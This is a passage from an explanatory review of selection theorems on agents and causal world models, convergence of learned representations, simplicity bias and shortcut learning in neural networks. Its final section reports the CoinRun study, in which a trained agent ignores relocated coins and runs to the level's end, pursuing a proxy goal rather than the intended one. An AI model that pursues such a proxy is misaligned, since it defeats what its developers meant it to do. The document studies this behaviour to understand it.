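Theorem 2 allows a regret of up to δ under each shift, measured as the difference in expected reward. When δ is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. If the ferryman's regret can be as high as 0.05 pounds, he can switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the observer can infer only that the probability of high water with the sluice shut is between 0.16 and 0.24. If the probability with the sluice open were 0.22, the observer could not tell whether the sluice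 affected the chance of high water. The recovered graph can therefore omit weak causal links, but it contains no false ones. Theorem 3 states the converse, that an agent with a slightly inaccurate causal model can find policies whose regret is proportional to the inaccuracy.

Richens and Everitt tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables and a choice between two actions. They simulated the agents by computing the best action and picking at random between the two whenever the worse one also met the regret bound. With the bound set at 30 per cent of the difference in value between the actions, the procedure found the direction of causation in about 90 per cent of environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The experiment shows that the procedure tolerates imperfect choices, but it does not test whether training produces a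 causal model.

The theorems assume, among other things, that the best policy depends on the environment. If the large boat earned more than the small one at every water level, the ferryman could always send it without knowing anything about the river. The theorems also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its reward. This excludes most control problems, although Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to them.

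The agent is also told what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the result stronger, because an agent that can manage without the announcement could ignore it. Adapting to unannounced shifts requires everything an agent needs to know to adapt to announced ones. But the regret bound is much harder to meet without an announcement. On its first example in an unknown environment, an agent in the two-feature problem can guarantee no more than 75 per cent, and it reaches 89 per cent only after 25 unlabelled examples. The theorem applies to such an agent only once it has enough evidence to perform well. An agent that always follows A meets its floor requirement, but the theorem implies little about what it knows.

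Adapting to a change can involve ignoring a feature. Suppose the agent learns that someone has reversed each value of B in environment 1 with probability q. B then matches the label with probability 0.9 − 0.8q. The best policy follows B when q is below 0.19, follows A when q is between 0.19 and 0.81, and predicts the opposite of B when q is higher. An observer who saw the agent only in the middle range would think that it never used B.

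### A robot hand that could have learned either

In robotics, *domain randomisation* means training a robot in many simulated worlds that differ in properties such as friction, size and weight, so that the real world resembles one more variation. OpenAI used it in 2019 to train a robotic hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The hand's control network had a memory, but it did not receive the physical properties of each simulated world.

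The network could have learned a grip that works tolerably for every cube, or it could have estimated each cube's properties and adjusted its grip. Suppose a medium grip succeeds 85 per cent of the time on every cube, while the right grip for each cube succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Always using the medium grip gives a regret of 0.11, so learning to estimate the properties could improve performance. If the simulated cubes barely differed, estimating would help very little. OpenAI automatically widened the range of variation as the hand improved, which made it harder for any single grip to work on every cube.

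The OpenAI team trained probes, small models that read a chosen variable from a network's activations, on the memory of the network controlling the hand. The probes predicted properties such as the cube's size better than chance, so the memory contained information about the cube, but the network may not have used it. When the team erased the memory in the middle of a task, the hand slowed down and then recovered. The network may have had to estimate the cube's properties again, but it also lost any record of what the fingers were doing, which could explain the slowdown too. A more specific test would replace only the stored information about size with that from a larger cube and check whether the fingers open wider.

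### How much causal knowledge each requirement forces

In the two-feature example, an agent needs to know only that A is dependable to meet the floor requirement, but to meet a regret requirement across many shifts, it must know how the variables affect each other. Richens and colleagues point out that this is strictly more knowledge than an agent needs to pursue new goals in an unchanged environment.

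In the ferry example, imagine a second river where the water level affects the sluice instead. The water is high on 35 per cent of days, and a keeper opens the sluice on 60 per cent of high-water days and 14 per cent of low-water days. Each combination of sluice and water level is then as common as on the first river. If each day is independent of the last, the same table of probabilities for tomorrow's combination applies to both rivers. That table is enough to plan for any goal, so an agent can act optimally for every goal without knowing which river it is on.

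But suppose engineers force the sluice open. On the first river the water is now high with probability 0.7, and the large boat has an expected profit of 0.4 pounds. On the second, the probability stays at 0.35, and the large boat has an expected loss of 0.3 pounds. To adapt to this shift, a ferryman must know whether the sluice affects the water or the water affects the sluice.

An agent that succeeds at many goals must still have some causal knowledge, because it has to predict the effects of its own actions. Nayebi's Corollary 1 makes this precise. It assumes that the transition probabilities differ by at most ε from the interventional ones, which describe what happens when an action is imposed whatever the circumstances. The model recovered from the agent's bets then predicts the effects of interventions with the same average error as before, plus at most ε. Suppose that past crews steered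 north mostly in good weather and reached harbour 90 per cent of the time, but that a boat ordered north whatever the weather would reach it 80 per cent of the time. If someone mistook the crews' record for the effect of steering north, ε would be 0.1.

A *counterfactual* question is about what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi's Corollary 2 shows that even perfect knowledge of the effects of interventions is not generally enough to answer such questions. Suppose a boat can take a north or a south channel. In one world, a storm closes both channels on half of all days, chosen at random. In another, a shifting sandbank closes exactly one channel each day, also chosen at random with equal probability. In both worlds, each channel is open half the time. But if a crew took the north channel today and got through, they would also have got through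 the south channel in the first world and not in the second.

A crew that can try only one channel a day has the same chance of reaching any future goal in both worlds, so it can act optimally without knowing which world it is in. If each action always had the same result in a given state, this problem would disappear, because anyone who knew what an action will do would also know what it would have done if it had been taken.

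## What the theorems leave open about how a network is organised

A crew that can no longer consult the tide table must have kept some information about the tide if it regularly chooses well between the shallow channel and the longer route. If a neural network steers the boat instead, one might make four different claims about the tide:

- An observer can compute it from the network's behaviour.
- A probe can read it from the network's activations, the values its units take as it works.
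- The network stores it in a simple form, perhaps in a part of its own.
- The network uses it to choose actions.

The theorems support these claims very unequally.

### What each theorem supports

The recovery theorems are about behaviour. The procedure of Richens and colleagues needs only the policy, so it works even on a system whose weights are private, but it does not imply that any activation represents the recovered probability. For example, the boat's 0.8 chance of reaching harbour never changes, so a network that bets "more than k" whenever k is below 8 can store the 8 as a fixed weight. A probe that looked for an activation tracking the probability would then find none.

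The tide does change, so the network has to keep track of it in memory. Nayebi's aliasing theorem shows that an agent with low enough regret cannot give the same memory state to histories that clearly call for opposite bets. Some function of the memory therefore separates low tide from high, but the theorem does not limit how complicated that function is. If only an elaborate probe can find the tide, it may be unclear how much of the result comes from the probe's own computation. Richens and colleagues note this ambiguity, but add that probing can reveal knowledge that their method misses, for example in an agent that plans badly.

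No theorem so far shows that a network stores information about its world in a simple or modular way. The theorems only partly support the claim that the network uses this information. A low-regret agent must act differently at low and high tide, so its actions depend on the tide somehow. But it may store several copies of the information and act on only one, and it may respond to the tide by following a fixed rule instead of planning.

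The usual way to test whether a network uses a representation is to alter an activation and see whether behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that requiring such a match comes close to assuming a causal world model from the start. Assuming the match would be circular, but finding it in an experiment that could have failed is still evidence.

### A table that passes every test

A large lookup table shows how little the theorems imply about organisation. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. If the agent bets on "at most k" or "more than k" successes in 100 attempts, k can take 101 values, so a table of 202,000 entries can list the right opening bet for every combination of transition and k. Another 2,000 entries can give the best move from each state towards each of the 100 state-action pairs the agent may have to try.

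If the entries are right, this agent has zero regret on all these bets. It also contains a world model in the theorem's sense, because an observer can recover the transition probabilities from its entries. But the agent never predicts an outcome or compares two plans. Whoever filled in the table needed to know the environment, and that knowledge is spread over thousands of entries. The table is consistent with the theorems, but it shows that an agent can have low regret without planning.

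Such tables soon become too big to build. If a crew in fog gets 50 glimpses of rock or sand, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible histories. A table with a row for each would do no better than a count of the rock glimpses, which has only 51 possible values. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues on these grounds that tables are plausible only in fairly simple environments. It adds that a table can only interpolate naively for an input or goal it does not list.

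### The agent-like structure problem

The *agent-like structure problem*, part of Wentworth's programme, is to determine when a system that performs robustly must have separate parts for world modelling, goals and search, rather than just behave as if it had them.

One sketch of the desired theorem starts with all possible policies and a varied class of environments, then removes any policy that performs too poorly or takes too many bits to describe. The theorem would show how agent-like the remaining policies must be. The limit on description length is meant to exclude lookup tables.

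*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how strict that limit has to be. Suppose a table has N entries, counting inputs and outputs, and the i-th distinct string appears nᵢ times. Even with the best possible compression, it takes up at least

Σ nᵢ log₂(N/nᵢ) bits.

If M inputs all have different outputs, a pure table needs 2M log₂(2M) bits to store them. A program a million bits long therefore cannot be a pure table if it answers about 31,400 such inputs correctly. For yes-or-no questions the threshold is about 53,500 inputs, because the table can use very short codes for its two outputs.

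The calculation assumes that the table stores every input. If a program can work out a row number from the input, it needs to store only the answers. A million-bit program could then hold nearly a million one-bit answers. Programs can also combine computation with lookup. For example, to square the last digit of a number, a program might calculate the digit and then look up its square in a ten-row table.

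Excluding lookup tables still leaves systems that do not plan. The rule "keep your left hand on the wall" is very short and will get a robot through any maze without loops. Excluding it would require adding environments where it fails. A limit on computing time could favour the table unless size is also limited, because looking up an entry is usually faster than planning.

Even a system that plans may have no separate world model. A ship's crew could plan a route by sketching one plausible chart, adjusting the route slightly to suit it, throwing the chart away and repeating this thousands of times. The final route would reflect everything the crew knows about the waters, but the crew would never have a chart showing its best guess.

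### Informational modularity

Three of Nayebi's corollaries apply the aliasing theorem to particular kinds of task family and seem to reveal more about internal organisation. In all three, δ̄ is the average regret over pairs of histories that end in the same observation, and c(γ) is the factor from the betting lemma.

Corollary 3 divides the tests into non-overlapping blocks, where block i has probability pᵢ. Let qᵢ be the probability that a random pair of histories shares a memory state although a random test from block i calls for opposite bets after them, each with a margin of at least γ. Then for every block,

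qᵢ ≤ 2δ̄ / (pᵢ c(γ)).

Overall regret is the weighted sum of the regrets on the blocks, so no block's regret can exceed δ̄/pᵢ. The proof then applies the aliasing theorem within each block.

Suppose 90 per cent of a crew's tests depend on the tide and 10 per cent on the wind. With an average regret of 0.01 and γ = 0.3, the bound is 0.03 for the tide and 0.27 for the wind. If only 1 per cent of tests depended on the wind, the bound would be above 1, so the crew could forget the wind completely.

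Nayebi calls this result "informational modularity". It means that the memory preserves the distinctions that each block tests. It does not mean that each block has its own circuit, as two ways of storing the tide and the wind in a pair of units show:

| What the crew must remember | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Low tide, east wind | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Low tide, west wind | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
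| High tide, east wind | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| High tide, west wind | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both codes keep all four situations distinct, so both allow zero regret. In Code A, the first unit holds the tide and the second holds the wind. Code B is the same except that a west wind flips the first unit, so the tide is low when the two units agree and high when they differ.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. It can identify the tide correctly in every state of Code A. In Code B, the average activations are (½, ½) for the two low-tide states and also for the two high-tide states. Whatever weights the probe uses, its average total is the same for both tides, so no threshold can separate them. It can classify at most three of the four states correctly. A nonlinear probe that checks whether the units differ classifies all four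 correctly.

Damage also affects the two codes differently. Losing the second unit in Code A destroys only the record of the wind. In Code B it destroys both records, because a 0 in the first unit could mean low tide with an east wind or high tide with a west wind. Nayebi's discussion lists "modular specialization" among the regularities to expect as systems become more capable, but Corollary 3 does not distinguish Code A from Code B.

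### Regime-tracking

Corollary 4 limited how often an agent could confuse the two environments in the two-feature example. It applies more generally to any hidden condition, or *regime*, that changes which bet is best. The evaluation first draws a regime and then a test from that regime's distribution, and different regimes may share tests. The corollary assumes that two histories can require opposite clear bets on the same test only if they come from different regimes. The probability that two histories from different regimes share a memory state and require opposite clear bets on the drawn test is then at most 2δ̄/c(γ).

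An animal might have to decide whether to cross an open field that looks the same in a quiet season as when hawks are about. If it kept a lasting record of hawks, it would be wary across many activities. Nayebi compares such records to the bodily and emotional states that influence behaviour across tasks.

Nayebi presents this as a claim about functional organisation that does not depend on any theory of emotion or subjective experience. The same kind of record can exist without emotion, as when a harbour master flies a flag to warn a fishing fleet during the storm season. The bound also does not require a single record that affects every activity. The animal could satisfy the corollary with separate records about hawks, stored in different forms, one for crossing fields and another for leaving its burrow.

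### Convergence up to relabelling

Corollary 5 gives conditions under which two agents must have equivalent memories. For each history, list every test in the family and mark it "yes" if its probability is at least ½ + γ, "no" if it is at most ½ − γ, and "unclear" otherwise. The corollary assumes that:

- both agents' average regret goes to zero on the same pairs of histories and the same tests;
- each agent's memory is minimal, so histories with the same list share a memory state;
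- for almost every pair of histories with different lists, there is a positive probability of drawing a test that is a clear "yes" after one and a clear "no" after the other.

On the histories covered by the evaluation, each agent's memory then makes exactly the distinctions in the lists. The list determines the memory state because the memory is minimal, and the memory state determines the list because of vanishing regret and the third assumption. One can therefore use the list to translate either agent's memory states into the other's without loss.

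The third assumption is stronger than it looks. With γ = 0.3, a storm probability of 0.9 counts as "yes" and 0.6 as "unclear", so two histories with these probabilities have different lists. But the storm test does not call for opposite bets after these two histories, so the assumption requires another test that does.

Minimality is even less likely to hold in a trained network. Suppose one crew remembers only the tide, and another remembers the tide and the colour of the last ship it passed. Both can choose perfectly between the two routes. We can work out the first crew's memory from the second's, but not the reverse, because the first crew never recorded the colour. Any superfluous detail that only one crew remembers makes their memories inequivalent in this way.

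Even when every assumption holds, the translation may be an arbitrary relabelling. Codes A and B are equivalent by this standard, although a linear probe for the tide works on only one of them. They also differ in which situations they place close together. Low tide with an east wind is far from high tide with a west wind in Code A but close to it in Code B.

### Do trained networks converge?

The best-known claim that real networks converge is stronger, because it concerns which things a network treats as similar. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and text as shadows of the same world.

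Huh and colleagues expect different networks to end up with similar representations, partly because of the *contravariance principle* of Cao and Yamins (2024), which is that an easy goal has many solutions and a hard goal comparatively few. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Huh and colleagues also expect larger networks to be better at finding the best solution and to have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

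Nayebi offers Corollary 5 as a formal counterpart to these ideas, but it supports only part of the argument. Harder task families reduce the number of ways an agent can safely merge histories, but not the number of ways to label the memory states that remain. There are 24 ways to assign four codes, one to each of four states, and 40,320 ways to do the same with eight. For the codes to converge as well, something other than performance has to favour some codes over others.

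Huh and colleagues measured how similar two networks were by finding the ten items each network represented as most similar to a given item, then calculating what fraction of the two lists matched. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models when compared on Wikipedia images and their captions. That similarity reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

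Codes A and B show how much this measure differs from the equivalence in Corollary 5. Comparing the two nearest neighbours of each state gives a score of 0.5, below the two thirds expected by chance with only four items.

Huh and colleagues also proved convergence for an idealised world. In that world, certain learners come to treat two observations as more similar the more their rate of occurring together exceeds chance. If each kind of sensor records every event without losing information, these statistics are the same for images and text, and so are the learned similarities. Real captions and photographs each leave things out, so the proof does not cover them.

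### Tests in 2026

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger networks can seem more alike when they are not. Wider networks can score higher by chance on some measures, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the pairing between the two networks' items many times and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the evidence for convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between items were not similar. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret because the local and global measures also differ in what they compare.

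In the original test, the ten nearest neighbours came from a set of only 1,024 items, so a network could match a car with another car because nothing closer was available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With more to choose from, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose and a language model a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed stable as the set grew when the comparison used the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten. The two kinds of model therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words.

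Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer agree more with vision models as they improve on reasoning benchmarks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this to short, noisy captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between agreement with a vision model and scores on a general-knowledge exam was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were cut to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test. With good captions, agreement between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues measured agreement using ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so their results support convergence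 on broad categories and do not contradict the finding about details.

These comparisons are evidence about what networks learn in training, not about what good performance requires. Networks trained on overlapping parts of the internet may agree because of their shared data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation, because the hypothesis gives no criterion for what a representation is about. It suggests analysing representations by the tasks they serve. The selection theorems take this approach, but they concern the results of actions, while most of the convergence tests use still images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that extending the hypothesis to models that predict the effects of actions is largely unexplored.

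### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) proposed an opposing view, the *fractured entangled representation hypothesis*. A representation is fractured if a network represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, for instance by drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face separately. It is entangled if things that should be independent interfere with each other. They suggested that conventional training tends to produce both faults, even in networks whose output is excellent.

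Their evidence came from small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw nearly identical pictures. In the bred network for a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth without altering the rest of the face. Similar changes in the trained network mostly distorted the picture. Koepke and colleagues cite this work as evidence that networks can have the same function but different representations.

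According to the contravariance principle, easier goals have more possible solutions. Drawing a single picture is a very easy goal, so we should expect many different networks to achieve it. A network can draw the skull correctly without representing the fact that a mouth can open. The experiment shows that a network can produce good output and still be badly organised, but it doesn't show how common this is in large networks trained on many tasks.

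Strong agreement between large networks would not settle how they are organised either. If we rotate Code A by 45 degrees, each unit holds a mixture of tide and wind. The distances between states stay the same, so the two codes match perfectly on which states are neighbours, and a linear probe can still read the tide. But damage to either unit now affects the record of both tide and wind.

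## What training favours: simplicity bias and shortcuts

The theorems assume an agent that already has low regret on tasks that test its predictions. Training starts from random parameters and lowers the *loss*, a measure of error, on whatever data the developer supplies. Low training loss implies low regret only if the data contain enough of the tests that matter. Otherwise the network may have learned a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training distribution but fails when an accidental regularity of that distribution no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) popularised the term.

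### When only 5 per cent of tests tell the difference

Suppose a harbour master raises a flag whenever the tide table predicts high water. The prediction is correct on 95 per cent of days, and on the other 5 per cent a gale holds the tide back. A crew that follows the flag makes the same choices on ordinary days as a crew that understands tides and gales and so always knows the depth of the channel, but it makes the wrong choice on every gale day.

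If each wrong choice means certain failure where success was possible, the second crew has a regret of 1 on gale days and 0 on all others, which averages 0.05. An examiner who tolerates an average regret of 0.05 must therefore pass a crew that is wrong on every gale day. To guarantee that a crew errs on at most a tenth of gale days, the examiner would have to lower the limit to 0.005. Uncertain outcomes weaken the test further. If the better choice on gale days succeeds with probability 0.8 and the worse one with probability 0.2, the second crew's average regret is only 0.0375.

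The difference may not show up in the training data at all. If gales affect one day in a thousand, a logbook of 1,000 days has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, in which case following the flag fits every entry. Even if it contains a few gale days, a large network can memorise them one by one without learning anything about gales.

### Networks that ignore the better feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset with almost exactly this structure. It had two classes, and each example had 50 coordinates. The first coordinate was positive for one class and negative for the other, except in a tenth of the examples, where it was noise close to zero. A single threshold on it was therefore right 95 per cent of the time. Each of the other coordinates separated the classes perfectly, but the classes alternated along it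 in seven bands, so a classifier using only that coordinate needed several thresholds.

Networks trained without the first coordinate learned the bands and classified every new example correctly. Six networks of different sizes trained with it scored only 94 to 95 per cent on new examples. They did not use any of the 49 perfect coordinates, and their accuracy fell to 50 per cent when the researchers shuffled the first coordinate. Yet they classified 98.4 to 99.9 per cent of their training examples correctly. They had presumably memorised most of the exceptions, so it was hard to tell from their training accuracy that they had not learned the better rule.

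In a second dataset, each image showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks scored 100 per cent using only the digit, although one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the vehicles. Neither combining several networks nor training them on deliberately perturbed images made them use the vehicles.

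Shah and colleagues attributed these results to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple functions before, or instead of, more complex ones that fit equally well. They built their datasets to expose the bias, and only conjectured that it is as extreme elsewhere. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks do generally learn to detect the vehicles in the stacked images, if one takes a network's top-ranked components as its most important features. Networks may therefore neglect the vehicles less completely than it first appeared.

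### What counts as simple

Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. Others use the length of the shortest program that computes the function, or how quickly its output varies as the input changes. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that several definitions in use are not equivalent. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) states that earlier measurements relied on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes a measure based on frequency instead.

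A rule can be simple by one definition and not by another. Suppose a harbour has ten signal lamps, and ships may enter if an odd number are lit. One sentence describes the rule, so it is simple as a program. But changing any single lamp reverses the answer, so no rule varies more quickly with its input. Such rules tend to be hard for networks to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on rules of this kind in which transformers, the networks behind most language models, were so biased towards simplicity that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn.

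A world model can be simple in one sense and complex in another. A short set of equations may fully describe an environment, but their brevity makes the model easy to learn only if training favours short descriptions.

### Why training finds simple functions

One explanation is that most settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They set the parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a compression algorithm could shrink its list of 128 outputs. A function's probability was roughly proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of complexity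 halved it.

The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ, which cancels this effect, so a random network is about as likely to be complex as simple. The training data then make one more likely than the other. Suppose the data give the right answers for 64 inputs, and the true function has a complexity of 20 bits. In an idealised calculation, a random network with a complexity of 20 bits computes the true function with probability 2⁻²⁰. A random network of very high complexity matches all 64 answers with a probability of only about 2⁻⁶⁴. The true function is therefore 2⁴⁴ times as likely as all the functions of that higher complexity that fit the data put together. A learner with no bias would choose among 2⁶⁴ functions that fit, and would do no better than chance on the other inputs.

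Mingard and colleagues weakened the simplicity bias in one type of network by drawing its initial parameters from a wider range. After training, these networks did much worse than those with the original bias when the true function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex. The researchers saw the same pattern on handwritten digits and photographs. This is good evidence that the bias helps networks to generalise, although the researchers allow that gradient descent may add other useful biases.

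Another explanation is the order in which gradient descent learns. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show that a wide network can behave like a much narrower one during training, gaining one effective unit at each stage. In the simplest case, a linear network with very small initial weights, the weights for each pattern in the data grow exponentially at a rate set by the pattern's strength. Suppose two patterns have strengths 2 and 1, and all weights start at 0.0001. When the weights for the stronger pattern reach 1, those for the weaker one have reached only 0.01. The loss falls as the network learns the stronger pattern, then stays almost flat until the weights for the weaker one are large enough to matter. If training stops on this plateau, the network has learned only the stronger pattern.

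*Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn how the classes differ on average, then how pairs of variables vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. It also raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that the frequent patterns in natural data happen to be simple. If so, a developer could counteract the bias by making the important cases more common in the data.

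Learning one feature can also prevent a network from learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. Classification networks usually minimise −log p, where p is the probability they give to the correct answer. Each example then pushes the network's output towards that answer with a strength proportional to 1 − p. At the start of training, with two classes and p at 0.5, the push is 0.5. Once a shortcut has raised p to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, so the network gets fifty times less signal for learning a slower feature from the same example.

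*Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues, demonstrates this with a network of 500 hidden units that sorted points on a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and drew a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes, the network used only one coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual penalties on large weights made no difference. Penalising large *outputs* restored the curved boundary, because it kept the network from becoming so confident that the training examples no longer changed its weights.

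Starvation readily explains why a network neglects a feature that agrees with its shortcut. But on exceptions, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, p is close to 0 and the push is strongest. In the dataset with seven bands, the networks seem to have responded by memorising the exceptions, after which those examples also produced little push.

### Where the bias helps and where it hurts

The strength of the bias depends on the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the *activation function*, which determines how each unit responds to its total input. The most common choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers searched for the activation function that gave the best results on new data, rather than choosing an alternative by hand.

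The search for better activation functions found little improvement on ReLU for classifying images. It found better ones for predicting numerical values, for data in tables and for arithmetic with remainders, and the networks using them usually computed more complex functions. A single activation function learned from 22 arithmetic tasks averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy on them, compared with 19.9 per cent for ReLU.

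Teney and colleagues also trained networks on ten classes of images, each combining a digit with a photograph. Networks with ReLU activations relied on the digit and scored no better than chance when only the photograph matched the label. A different activation function made them use the photograph more, but after enough further training they again relied mainly on the digit. A developer can therefore weaken a shortcut by changing the network's design, though doing so did not remove the shortcut in this experiment.

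### When a world model is the simpler solution

Simplicity bias can also favour a world model when a system must handle many different rewards. In the earlier environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a list of the best actions for one reward takes about 46 bits. A world model's 1,900 parameters take 19,000 bits at ten bits each. If a program that can plan for any reward takes another 20,000 bits, the model and planner together take 39,000, the same as separate lists for about 840 rewards. For ten rewards, the lists are more than eighty times shorter, but the lists for 10,000 rewards take 464,000 bits, far more than the model and planner.

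Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, extend this reasoning to imperfect rules. They add the number of bits needed to describe a rule to the number needed to correct its predictions on the training data:

total cost = description length + number of examples × average cost per example.

A complex rule is worth its extra length once there are enough examples that the simpler rule gets wrong. The flag is wrong on 5 per cent of days, so correcting its predictions takes about 0.29 bits a day. If a rule that also accounts for gales never errs but takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it uses fewer bits in total after about 35,000 days. If gales affect only one day in a thousand, this takes about 880,000 days. If the data contain no gales, the flag rule always uses fewer bits.

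Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits whose colour offered a simple shortcut. With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to the digit's shape. In another version, each image carried a small watermark that revealed its environment, but using the watermarks meant memorising many patterns. With enough data, networks switched from shape to watermarks. This lowered their training error, but relying on watermarks would fail in a new environment. Training on less data prevented this kind of reliance, which invariance methods are also designed to prevent. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

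The agreement is impressive, but the theory does not explain what makes a feature simple. Marty and colleagues estimated each feature's description length from how quickly a network learned that feature alone, and the theory then predicts which feature a network will favour when several are available.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that the choice of optimiser can determine whether a network learns a shared structure. In one experiment, a network had to convert the numbers 1 to 4 into four fixed outputs. The numbers were given in seven different codes, and the outputs were produced on seven different channels. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of code and channel. The layer shared by all pairings was large enough for the network to memorise the 14 separately, but a network that learned one common representation of the four numbers could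 handle all 49.

Ordinary gradient descent learned the common representation, and the network gave correct answers for the 35 pairings left out of training. The researchers also tried a simplified version of Muon, a popular optimiser that learns strong and weak patterns at the same rate. The resulting network fitted the 14 training pairings equally well but did poorly on the others, so good training performance did not require the shared structure. Gradient descent learned that structure because of its bias towards simple solutions. Without that bias, the other optimiser produced a network that memorised the training pairings.

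Two things weaken the inference from this toy network to world models in general. First, real tasks may have solutions that are shorter than both a full model and a list of separate rules. A crew could do well on many routes by heading towards the harbour lights, and sequence models can predict well with incoherent world models. Second, training may not favour the shortest description. Addition modulo 27, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 27, takes one line of arithmetic or a table of 729 answers. Yet Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks often memorised their training examples long before they could answer new ones, and some never could.

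### Network size and training length

A network must be large enough to represent a complex rule, but extra capacity does not by itself make the network learn one. In an experiment by Shah and colleagues, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the one simple feature in its data, even though each of the 249 complex features predicted the class perfectly. Teney and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network's width changed its capacity but not its bias. Extra capacity can even help a network keep relying on a shortcut, by making it easier to memorise the exceptions.

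Longer training has different effects on different tasks. It allowed some networks to progress from memorising to the general rule in the arithmetic tasks, changed nothing on the plane with a narrow gap, and strengthened the shortcut on the combined images. Dragutinović and colleagues also saw a shift towards the shortcut when they trained networks on digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the answer. Under ordinary gradient descent, the network relied on the digit alone for much of training and only later started using the pixel. With Muon, it started using the pixel earlier. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, however, the network relied more on the digit with Muon than with ordinary gradient descent, because ordinary gradient descent now learned the pixel first.

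More training helps only if reducing the remaining errors moves the network towards the better rule. If the shortcut makes no errors on the training data, or the network has memorised the exceptions, further training has little to correct, and the developer has to change the data.

### CoinRun and the variety of training tasks

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent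 keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

In training, "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same place, so an agent following either rule could have zero regret. The result does not contradict the selection theorems, because this agent had low regret only on levels where going right also reached the coin. Its regret would have been high on a task family with moved coins.

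The agent's two components had learned different shortcuts. The component that chose actions had learned to go right, while the *critic*, which estimated future reward, had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character was next to that wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the character went through and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

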